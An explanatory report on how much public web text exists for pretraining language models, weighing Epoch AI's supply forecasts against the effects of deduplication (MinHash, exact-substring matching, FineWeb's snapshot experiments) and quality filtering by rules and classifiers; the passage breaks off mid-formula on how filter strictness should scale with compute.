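# How deduplication and quality filtering shrink the stock of text for training language models

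## How the stock of training text is estimated

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions on a vast body of text. The text is divided into tokens, which average about 0.8 of an English word, and one full pass over a dataset is called an epoch. Most of the text comes from the public web. Most open training sets start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages released in periodic snapshots, and many pages appear in more than one snapshot.

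Developers delete most of the text they collect. Deduplication removes text that is identical or nearly identical to text they already hold, and quality filters remove documents or lines that look poor. The remaining text has to supply training runs that grow several-fold every year, so researchers have tried to estimate when those runs will need more text than people have put on the public web. Their estimates depend on how they count the text and how much of it they assume developers can use.

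### Why larger runs need more text

Training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C = 6ND FLOP. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of compute, and researchers call that split compute-optimal. Substituting N = D/20 into the formula gives C = 0.3D², or D = √(C/0.3). The text needed therefore grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A compute-optimal run of that size would use about 41 trillion tokens.

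Many developers deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter, a practice known as overtraining, because a smaller model trained on more text costs less to run. At a given compute budget, training at k times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters multiplies the text needed by √k.

### Epoch AI's 2022 estimate

Epoch AI also produced the best-known estimate of the supply. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of text in general and the stock of high-quality text separately. For text in general, they combined five models based on quantities such as recorded speech, the output of internet users and the pages in search engines. The combined estimate ranged from about 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. They had little confidence in the top of that range, which would require something like recording the world's phone calls and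 messages.

They estimated the stock of high-quality text with a quite different method, which explains why the later revision moved so far. They looked at the composition of three existing training sets and found that about half of each was scraped web text, with books, scientific papers, news and code making up most of the rest. They then counted the words in digital books (0.6 to 1.8 trillion), papers (0.6 to 1 trillion) and public code (0.3 to 4.2 trillion), and assumed that these would form 30–50% of any good dataset. This gave an estimate of 9 trillion words, with a 90% interval of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest training set at the time already contained 2 trillion. Under this method, the web could contribute only in proportion to these other sources, however many web pages existed.

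Datasets were growing by more than 50% a year and the supply by a few percent, so the forecast was that high-quality text would run out around 2024, and almost certainly before 2027. For the remaining text, the median dates were 2032 if datasets kept growing at their historical rate and 2040 if the supply of compute limited their growth. In a shorter companion piece, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla et al. (2022) polled colleagues and put the chance that a lack of data would markedly slow the scaling of AI by 2040 at only about 20%. They were cautious partly because somebody might learn to extract good text from poor sources automatically.

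### The 2024 revision

The team rewrote the paper in 2024. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI's summary of the new version, gives two reasons for the larger estimate. First, RefinedWeb, a dataset of filtered and deduplicated Common Crawl pages, had shown in 2023 that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform models trained on curated collections. The estimate of how much the web could contribute therefore no longer depended on the supply of books, and the estimate of high-quality text rose fivefold. Second, other researchers had found that a model can train on the same text for several epochs with little loss in performance, which increased the effective supply by a further factor of two to five.

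The new estimate starts from the number of pages in Google's index, which Google does not publish. Villalobos and colleagues inferred it from word frequencies. They chose 100 common and rare words, measured how often each occurs in a sample of clean web documents, and compared that with the number of results Google reports. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index would hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. For comparison, Common Crawl had 75 billion unique addresses.

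The rest is multiplication. At about 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, a page holds 1,750 tokens:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The team ran the calculation as a simulation, with a range for each uncertain input, and got a median of 510 trillion tokens and an interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. These figures describe the raw stock, before deduplication or quality filtering.

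Two adjustments turn it into what Epoch AI calls the effective stock. The team judged that developers can use 10–40% of deduplicated web text without hurting the model, and that repetition makes each remaining token worth three to five. The middle of the first range, on a logarithmic scale, is 20%, and the middle of the second is 3.9. So:

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.9 ≈ 400 trillion tokens

The adjustments for quality and repetition nearly cancel, so the figure "adjusted for quality" is close to the raw count. The calculation finds about 100 trillion tokens of good text on the web and assumes that a model will train on them four times, which gives the total of 400 trillion. The adjustments don't cancel at the ends of their ranges. Using the low end of both multiplies the raw stock by 0.3, and using the high end of both multiplies it by 2. The result could therefore be anywhere from about 150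 to 1,000 trillion tokens, even before accounting for uncertainty about the number of pages.

Villalobos and colleagues show an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens in a figure but give about 300 trillion in the summary, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They also write there that the stock would suffice for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By the square-root rule, such a run needs 408 trillion tokens, so the forecast seems to be based on the larger estimate. The difference matters little because it amounts to about four months of growth in demand.

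These estimates leave out text that search engines cannot reach. In the paper's appendix, Villalobos and colleagues estimated, to within a factor of ten, that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about as much text as the indexed web, and that instant messages add more than a quadrillion tokens of unknown quality. They thought developers were unlikely to use much of this text, for legal reasons and because competing companies each control part of it. Even if developers got the closed platforms' text, it would delay a shortage by only a couple of years.

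### When demand meets supply

The paper estimates that training datasets grow about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, they would reach the size of the effective stock in 2028 at the median, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Overtraining brings the median date forward to 2027 with five times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, and to 2025 with a hundred times. Both shifts follow from the square-root rule. Five times the ratio means √5, or about 2.2, times as much data, which is a little less than one year's growth. A hundred times the ratio means √100, or 10, times as much data, which is 2.6 years' growth.

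If the true stock is smaller than the estimate by a factor of k, the crossing comes ln k ÷ ln 2.4 years earlier. Halving the usable share of the web, as a developer would by filtering twice as strictly as Epoch AI assumed, makes the date about 0.8 years earlier. Cutting the share to a tenth makes it 2.6 years earlier. The forecast date is not very sensitive to such errors because demand grows exponentially.

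The size of the largest run that the text can support is much more sensitive to the amount of text, because compute grows with the square of the data. Halving the text cuts the compute it can support to a quarter. If only a tenth of the text remained, the limit would fall from 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to 5 × 10²⁶, the size of Grok 4. The largest known run would then have already reached the limit for compute-optimal training.

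Using up the stock of text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep adding parameters while holding the dataset fixed, which is the opposite of overtraining. In a simple model with 300 trillion tokens, Villalobos and colleagues found that this could produce as much improvement as a hundredfold increase in compute-optimal training. Reaching that improvement would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and the gains would shrink for three to six years before levelling off.

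### Where the estimate is weak

The most serious gap in the calculation is that it has no step for subtracting duplicate text. It multiplies the number of pages by the text per page, counting each page once, but different pages often carry the same text. If 300 news sites reprint a press release, its words enter the raw stock 300 times. The 10–40% share, however, refers to text that has already been deduplicated. Google leaves some of the pages it crawls out of its index because of their quality, which may remove some copies, but the paper doesn't estimate how many.

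Leaving duplicates in the raw stock and then multiplying by three to five to allow for repetition also counts repetition twice. A model that reads the same press release on 300 pages has in effect read it for 300 epochs. If half the text in the index duplicates other text, the effective stock is closer to 200 trillion tokens than 400 trillion, and the crossing moves to about 2027.

The quality range rests on only two studies, which is less evidence than its place in the formula would suggest. The usable share changes fourfold across the range, which shifts the forecast by about 1.6 years. The page count is also uncertain. The team took Google's result counts from a programming interface, but Google's ordinary search page shows counts about half as large for the same words. Using those lower counts would halve the estimated stock again.

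Most of these doubts suggest that there is less text than the headline figure. Each one alone moves the date when the text runs out by no more than a couple of years, but together they could put that date in the past.

### What developers have disclosed

One check on the forecast is the amount of text developers say they have used. The figures below come from Epoch AI's table of training datasets, except for the last row. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes that run, which an open research project began in August 2026 to train its largest model. The final column applies the square-root rule to each model's compute.

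| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Training FLOP | Compute-optimal tokens for that FLOP (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | April 2024 | 15 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 30 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 36 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 16 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 |
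| GLM 4.5 (Zhipu AI) | August 2025 | 23 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 |
| Marin 535B | August 2026 (planned) | 18 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |

Every model in the table was trained on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, from about three times as much for Llama 3 to eleven times for Llama 4 Maverick. The comparison is rough because Hoffmann's ratio describes models that use all their parameters on every token, and every model here except Llama 3 uses only a fraction of them for each token. Still, overtraining is clearly the norm, so the earlier dates in Epoch AI's forecast deserve more weight than the 2028 median.

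The growth rate held for a year. Multiplying Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens by 2.4 gives 36 trillion for April 2025, the amount Alibaba used for Qwen3. At the same rate, datasets would reach 86 trillion tokens in April 2026 and 400 trillion around the start of 2028. No developer in the table has disclosed a dataset close to the 2026 value. Epoch AI lists one larger dataset, 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is an estimate, and the smaller model OpenAI released on the same day is listed at 23 trillion. The companies with the largest training runs mostly don't disclose their dataset sizes, so it is unclear from public information whether growth has slowed or has continued undisclosed.

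Open projects give some idea of how much text anybody can assemble. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team pooled 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens before deduplication, most of them from a handful of labs that publish their data. That pool and Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are each less than a tenth of an effective stock of 400 trillion, but Qwen3's dataset is more than a third the size of the 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable text on which that figure is based.

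Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the stock of public human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. This is the same range as the year before, and the report includes no new measurement of duplication or quality. It estimates that datasets grow by a factor of 2.7 each year, slightly faster than in the 2024 paper, and concludes that the largest training runs could use all of this text before 2030, or sooner if developers overtrain. Epoch AI still expects training compute to keep growing until then. Images, audio and video might increase the public stock tenfold or more if training on them proves as useful as training on text, and models can also generate training text.

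## Removing duplicate text

Epoch AI's estimate includes no correction for duplicates. The size of that correction depends on what counts as a copy, and developers have used several definitions with very different results.

### Why the web repeats itself

Much of the repetition in Common Crawl comes from the crawler, which revisits addresses, often when the page hasn't changed, and reaches the same page through several addresses that differ only in the parameters at the end. Other copies are already on the web, such as mirrors of whole sites, news stories carried by several papers, licences, and pages that software fills in from a template. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) reports that the largest groups of near-identical pages each contained hundreds of thousands of documents. One group consisted of a standard notice that a WordPress plugin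 generates for search engines.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training set of three trillion tokens, reports how much text each of three deduplication steps removed. The first step kept one document per web address, which removed 53.2% of documents. The second removed exact copies at different addresses, along with empty documents. This cut the remaining documents by 14.9%, leaving about 40% of the original number. The last step targeted boilerplate, such as the byline under every article by the same author, and removed 18.7% of paragraphs.

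Developers remove repeats partly because models tend to memorise passages that recur many times in their training data. Repeats also waste training, since a model learns almost nothing new from the hundredth copy of a licence. The damage seems to grow with model size. Penedo and colleagues cite 2022 work by Hernandez and colleagues, which suggests that a hundred copies of a text harm a model with 1 billion parameters, while a few copies could be enough to harm one with 175 billion.

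### RefinedWeb, from crawl to dataset

RefinedWeb shows how much each stage of cleaning removes. The team blocked adult and fraudulent sites by their addresses, extracted the main text of each remaining page and kept only the English pages. This left 48% of the documents in Common Crawl, and the language step caused most of the loss. Simple rules then deleted stray lines, such as "like" counters, and removed pages with too much internal repetition, odd lengths or too many symbols, which left 23% of the documents. Deduplication halved the data again, to about 12% of the crawl, or 5 trillion tokens.

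RefinedWeb's filtering removed about half of the documents that reached it, though Epoch AI took the loss to be about 30%. The share of crawled documents remaining fell from 48% to 23%, a loss of 52%, and a separate table in the paper gives 50.8%. Epoch AI may have used the wrong denominator. Filtering removes about 25 of every 100 documents in the crawl, but only 48 of those 100 reach the filters, and the caption of the paper's diagram wrongly describes a similar figure, 24%, as a share of the remaining documents. The correction brings RefinedWeb closer to Epoch AI's assumption that 10–40% of web text is usable.

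To see whether the cleaning helped, Penedo and colleagues trained small models on the text from each stage and measured their average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model | Raw English text | After filtering | After filtering and deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 52.7% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens | 57.4% | 58.2% | 59.8% |

Deduplication added more than filtering did at both sizes. The team also deduplicated four datasets that other groups had published, and all four improved, by between 0.2 points on C4, where deduplication removed 8% of the text, and 2.9 points on a version of OSCAR published with its duplicates, where it removed 61%. Filtering was less reliable and made the models trained on that version of OSCAR slightly worse. However, Biderman and colleagues found that deduplication made little difference when they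 trained their Pythia models on The Pile, a curated collection, so the benefit may be smaller for text that people have already selected.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

A billion documents form 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which is too many to compare, so most developers use a shortcut called MinHash. *LSHBloom* (2024) proposes a version that needs less memory, and lists GPT-3, Gopher, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash.

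The program starts by listing every run of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. This measure is sensitive to small edits. A 500-word page has 496 runs, and changing one word alters five of them. Changing 14 scattered words, about 3% of the page, therefore alters 70 runs and gives the edited copy a similarity to the original of (496 − 70) / (496 + 70), or 0.75.

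Next, a hash function turns each run into an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each document. Two documents get the same smallest number when the run that produced it appears in both, which happens with probability s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a short list of numbers called its signature.

The program then divides each signature into r buckets of b numbers and treats two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one bucket agree. All b numbers in a given bucket agree with probability sᵇ, so the chance of at least one match is:

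P = 1 − (1 − sᵇ)ʳ

Finally, the program groups matching documents into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and C don't match. The program then keeps one document from each cluster at random.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 14 buckets of 8 numbers to build FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token set of English web text from the company Hugging Face. RefinedWeb used 450 buckets of 20. The main text of the RefinedWeb paper mistakenly gives 20 buckets of 450, but the appendix has the correct arrangement. With 20 buckets of 450, even two documents with a similarity of 0.99 would match only about 20% of the time.

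| Similarity (s) | Chance of a match, FineWeb | Chance of a match, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.9 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

RefinedWeb's settings separate copies from non-copies more sharply than FineWeb's, but they require 9,000 hash functions per document instead of 112. FineWeb's settings delete more pages that are only loosely alike and miss more pages whose similarity is just above the threshold.

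### How exact matching finds shared passages

MinHash compares whole documents, so it can miss a long disclaimer that appears in thousands of otherwise different pages. RefinedWeb's developers removed such passages with exact-substring matching. Their program joins all the documents into one sequence and builds a suffix array, which sorts every position in the sequence alphabetically by the text that starts there. Identical passages are next to each other in this array, so the program only has to compare neighbours. It marks any match of at least 50 tokens, merges overlapping matches and cuts them out of the documents.

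MinHash keeps one copy of each duplicated document, while RefinedWeb's exact matching deletes every copy of a repeated passage. Exact matching needs the whole dataset in memory, so RefinedWeb ran it after MinHash had reduced the text by nearly 40%.

Other pipelines, including Dolma's, use a Bloom filter, a compact record of which passages a program has already processed. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a benchmark for comparing ways to build training sets, notes that MinHash and its own Bloom-filter method define duplicates differently. Removal rates from different pipelines therefore can't be compared directly.

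### When removing more made models worse

After basic filtering, the 96 snapshots used for FineWeb contained about 36 trillion tokens. The FineWeb team expected stricter deduplication to give better models, so they ran MinHash across all the snapshots. They worked backwards from the newest and removed from each snapshot anything that a newer one already contained. This removed as much as 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens from this set, did little better than one trained on the text with its duplicates, and far worse than one trained on RefinedWeb.

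Penedo and colleagues examined a single snapshot from late 2013, labelled 2013-48. Deduplication had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. The team deduplicated the removed text against itself, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text performed better. When the team read samples, they found more advertising, keyword lists and badly formatted writing in the kept text.

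The order of processing helps to explain this. If a page stayed online for ten years, deduplication kept the copy in the 2023 snapshot and removed all the older ones. What remained of the 2013 snapshot was therefore mostly pages that never appeared again, and these tended to be of poor quality. The full dataset still contained the good pages, but they no longer had the extra weight that repetition had given them.

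The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page could survive once in every snapshot where it appeared. This left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. The team suggests that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 can do harm. They also tried milder ways of removing repeats across the 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one document per web address left 5.6 trillion, and three methods that removed repeated lines left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion. All four methods produced worse models than deduplicating each snapshot separately and stopping there.

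These results show that removing duplicates can change the mix of good and bad pages, but they are weaker evidence of how much repetition harms a model. Each test model was trained on 350 billion tokens, less than 2% of the larger set, so its training data included few of the repeats. The team illustrated the problem with an extreme case in which 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens each were exact copies of one another. A sample of 350 billion tokens would contain each document less than twice on average, while the full 20 trillion would contain each one 100 times. Repetition could therefore harm a model trained on all of FineWeb in ways that these tests were too small to detect.

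### How many of the tokens are unique

Published dataset sizes can therefore be several times larger than the number of unique tokens. Later filters cut FineWeb from 20 trillion tokens to its published 15 trillion. If those filters removed unique and repeated text at the same rate, keeping one document per web address would leave about 4 trillion tokens, and deduplicating across all the snapshots would leave about 3 trillion. On these estimates, a model trained on one pass through FineWeb sees its distinct text about four or five times. A single pass therefore already includes the amount of repetition Epoch AI allowed for when it multiplied its estimate of the stock by three to five.

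Epoch AI's figure needs a smaller correction, because crawling a page again doesn't add to the number of pages in Google's index, although copies at different addresses do. The closest measurement is Dolma's 14.9% for exact copies. Removing that share would reduce an effective stock of 400 trillion tokens to about 340 trillion, and removing near-copies would reduce it further. RefinedWeb's loss of about half is a poor guide to the size of that further reduction, because it includes pages that the crawler visited more than once.

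### Using repetition as a sign of quality

FineWeb's results suggested that the number of copies of a page is useful information. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) extended the pipeline to more than 1,000 languages. They deduplicated each language across all snapshots but recorded how many documents each cluster of duplicates had contained. They then repeated some documents in the training data according to their duplicate counts and signs of their quality, a step they call rehydration. In tests on nine languages, deduplication helped much more in some languages than in others, but rehydration improved results even where deduplication had helped little.

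*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese text, uses a similar scheme. It gives documents from larger clusters a higher weight, but caps the weight because very large clusters usually consist of spam or boilerplate. The cap fits the FineWeb team's suggestion that a few dozen copies of a document indicate something different from a few hundred thousand.

The Allen Institute for AI took a different approach with Olmo 3, a family of open models released in 2025. Basic filtering first reduced 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents to 38.7 billion. The institute's researchers considered duplicate counts a weak sign of quality, but they chose to remove nearly all repetition and later add some back in a controlled way.

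| Stage of Olmo 3's deduplication | Web documents left (billions) | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before deduplication | 38.7 | – |
| Exact copies | 12.8 | 67% of documents |
| Near-copies (MinHash) | 9.8 | 23% of documents |
| Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.7 | 14% of the text |

Olmo 3's developers, unlike RefinedWeb's, kept at least one copy of each repeated passage, which left them with about 8 trillion tokens of web text. They then scored the documents with a quality classifier and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Pages appear more than once in Olmo 3's training data because the classifier rated them highly, whereas FineWeb may contain duplicates of a page simply because it stayed online.

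### Duplicates in meaning

All these methods look for matching words, so they don't detect when one text is a translation of another. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) present evidence that training on a text and training on its translation have increasingly similar effects as models become more capable. They took 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu, the portion of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, and made altered versions by translating them, dropping words or changing capital letters. For each version they calculated the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that text would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models they were consistently more alike, so training on the second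 version would largely repeat the effect of training on the first.

Larger training sets also contain more of these near-repeats than one would expect from smaller samples. Kazdan and colleagues used a model to represent the meaning of about 190 million FineWeb-Edu documents as lists of numbers, then measured how close each document was to its nearest neighbour in samples of increasing size. Up to about a million documents, the average distance shrank at a predictable rate. Beyond 10 million it shrank much faster, even though the documents had already been through ordinary deduplication.

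They combine the two effects in a formula for the number of documents that provide independent training:

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents the model trains on, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ measures the agreement between the gradients of two texts with the same meaning, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the documents are drawn at random from K equally common meanings, each shares its meaning with (n − 1)/K others on average, and ρ determines how much each of these reduces the document's value.

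Suppose a model trains on 200 million documents containing 100 million distinct meanings (K). These are worth 200/1.2, or about 167 million, independent documents if ρ is 0.1, and 100 million if ρ is 0.5. Increasing the number of documents to 1 billion without adding new meanings triples the first figure to 500 million but raises the second only to 167 million. The total can never exceed K/ρ, which is 1 billion in the first case and 200 million in the second. The same dataset is therefore worth less to a model with a higher ρ, and ρ rises as models improve.

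The direct test of the effect on training was much more limited. Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. The smallest models performed about as well as they would have with unlimited text, while the larger ones fell increasingly behind. The repeats were exact copies, because models this small don't recognise repeated meanings, and the researchers describe this as a worst case. The experiment supports the idea that repetition harms larger models more, but the support for similar harm from translations and paraphrases still comes from the gradient measurements.

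## Filtering text for quality

Deduplication leaves many unique pages that are of little use for training, such as keyword lists and broken menus. Developers remove them with two kinds of quality filter, rules and classifiers. Rules delete pages or lines with a measurable defect, such as too little punctuation. Classifiers are small models that score each page, and developers keep only the pages above a chosen score. Rules typically remove between a fifth and a half of the text that reaches them, while the strictest classifiers remove 90% or more.

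### Filtering by rule

In building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues applied a standard set of quality and repetition rules before deduplication. After deduplication, they tested further rules from C4, an English dataset built from a 2019 snapshot. One of these rules deletes every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes menus and buttons but also headings and lists. It improved results on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the likeliest ending for a short passage, more than any other single C4 rule, but it deleted about 30% of all tokens. C4's other rules together deleted only about 7% and worked better than the punctuation rule alone, so the team adopted those instead.

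They then designed milder rules of their own. Their deduplication experiments had produced a better and a worse version of the same 2013 snapshot. They measured more than 50 properties of the text in each version and turned values that were more common in the worse one into 16 candidate rules. They tested these rules on small models and kept three.

| Pages the rule removes | Tokens removed |
|---|---|
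| At most 12% of lines end in punctuation | 10.1% |
| At least 10% of characters are in repeated lines | 12.5% |
| At least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.7% |

The three rules' separate removals add up to 26% of tokens, but together they remove about 22% because some pages break more than one rule. Using all three rules raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Removing 7% and then 22% from the 20 trillion tokens left after deduplication gives 14.5 trillion, close to FineWeb's published 15 trillion.

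### Filtering by classifier

The same team used a classifier to make FineWeb-Edu. They asked Meta's Llama 3 70B to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and told it to focus on school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. Running such a large model on all of FineWeb would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. They kept the pages that the classifier rated 3 or higher, because this threshold gave the best balance between scores on tests of knowledge and scores on other tests such as HellaSwag. Classifying all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

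Filtering the FineWeb dataset for educational text cut it from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, producing FineWeb-Edu. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 33% for a model of the same size trained on as many tokens of FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57% and the FineWeb model 46%.

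*DataComp-LM* describes an even larger reduction. The researchers started with 240 trillion tokens, extracted from every Common Crawl snapshot before 2023. They applied RefinedWeb's rules, removed duplicates and kept the tenth of the remaining text that a classifier scored highest. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the original pool. The classifier uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words. It was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from two sets of good examples: popular answers on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and a collection of instructions with model-written responses. It worked better than more elaborate methods, including asking a language model whether each page was helpful. Depending on the classifier and examples used, a 7-billion-parameter model scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU.

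Simple classifiers also take little compute to run. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a company's filtering pipeline, reports that a simple classifier scored 100 billion tokens in 30 minutes, while a small neural language model took more than 21 hours.

The larger drawback of filtering is the loss of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 240-trillion-token pool would be enough to train a model with 12 trillion parameters. FineWeb would be enough for one with 750 billion, DCLM-Baseline for 190 billion and FineWeb-Edu for 65 billion. A compute-optimal training run on DCLM-Baseline would use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

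### Good text lost to the tools

Some of this loss comes from the software used to process web pages, not from the pages themselves. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared two extractors, the programs that separate a page's text from its code, on 13 snapshots. Switching from the extractor used for FineWeb to jusText raised the number of high-quality tokens, as identified by FineWeb-Edu's classifier, by 28.6%. *Nemotron-CC* also found that the usual rules discarded 18.1% of the high-quality tokens, so it applied rules only to pages that its classifiers had rated poorly.

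An extractor that keeps more text doesn't always produce a better model. When Gowtham and colleagues ran two extractors on the same files from a December 2025 snapshot, one produced 54.6 billion English tokens and the other 35.5 billion, but a model trained on the smaller set scored higher. *DataComp-LM* found no such difference between the same two extractors, perhaps because the team had first applied RefinedWeb's rules, which removed the extra clutter.

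Classifiers also miss good text. Su and colleagues estimate that FineWeb-Edu's and DCLM's classifiers each find only about 10% of the high-quality tokens. They therefore combined three classifiers and kept each page's highest score, so a page needed a high score from only one of them. They also removed duplicates across all snapshots and compared the number of unique tokens in their dataset with estimates for other datasets. The last column below shows the model size that each dataset's unique tokens would support at 20 tokens per parameter.

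| Dataset | Total tokens (trillions) | Unique human-written tokens (trillions) | Compute-optimal parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 10 |
| FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | 5.4 | 1.1 | 55 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 | 1.0 | 50 |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 | 4.4 | 220 |

Nemotron-CC's other 1.9 trillion tokens are synthetic. Models with 8 billion parameters scored almost the same on MMLU after training on Nemotron-CC (53.0%) as on DCLM-Baseline (53.4%), even though Nemotron-CC has more than four times as much unique text. This suggests that DCLM's strict filtering discarded a lot of usable text. However, the synthetic text may account for part of the result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looser filtering.

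### What a quality score measures

A filter for quality also selects for subject and style. Penedo and colleagues compared samples from their two datasets, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, and found that FineWeb-Edu had proportionally more text about education, history and politics, and less about business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting Reddit posts and a collection of tweets that includes African American English. These results fit a concern reported in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) that classifiers may discard good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

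Stricter filtering with a classifier such as DCLM's can improve a model's benchmark scores while making it worse at predicting the classifier's good examples. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text chosen by classifiers with various sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on the easier ARC questions. Developers often assume that such classifiers find web pages resembling their good examples, in which case stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting those examples. With most sets, the predictions improved at first and then got worse as filtering became stricter. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the good examples less well than a model trained on unfiltered text.

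The explanation lies in how the classifier assigns scores. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of good examples and web pages gives page x the score:

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

Here p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the web. The ranking therefore depends on their ratio. Suppose encyclopedia-style pages make up 10% of the good examples and 5% of the web, while worked science problems make up 1% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. The ratios are 2 and 10, so a strict filter keeps the science problems and discards the encyclopedia pages, even though the good examples contain ten times as many encyclopedia pages as science problems.

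Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into ten groups by filter score. As the filter became stricter, models kept improving only on the high-scoring groups, which were also the closest to the ARC benchmark questions. Training on the filtered web text could give better benchmark results than training on the good examples. The filter helps mainly by removing pages typical of low-quality web text, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular page is useless.

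Filters also differ in which pages they keep. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions. They compared two versions of this method with DCLM's classifier, keeping the top 10% of pages each time. The three selections overlapped by only 19%. One version's selection overlapped with the classifier's by 32%, yet models trained on the two selections had nearly identical scores. One good filter can therefore discard much of the text that another would keep.

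### How strictness should depend on compute

The argument for loosening a filter as compute grows began with models that match images to captions. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) applied a popular filter to 128 million image-caption pairs and kept the best 10%. When training covered 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered set gave accuracy 7.5 points higher than the full set. After about 450 million examples, the full set gave higher accuracy. By then the model trained on the filtered set had seen each pair about 35 times and was learning little more from it.

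Mizrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models that never saw the same data twice. They filtered Nemotron-CC to its top 3%, 10% or 30%, or left it whole, and fitted curves to the results of training at many sizes. The best share was 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 10% at 10²² and 30% at 10²³. The trend roughly follows:

best share (%) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

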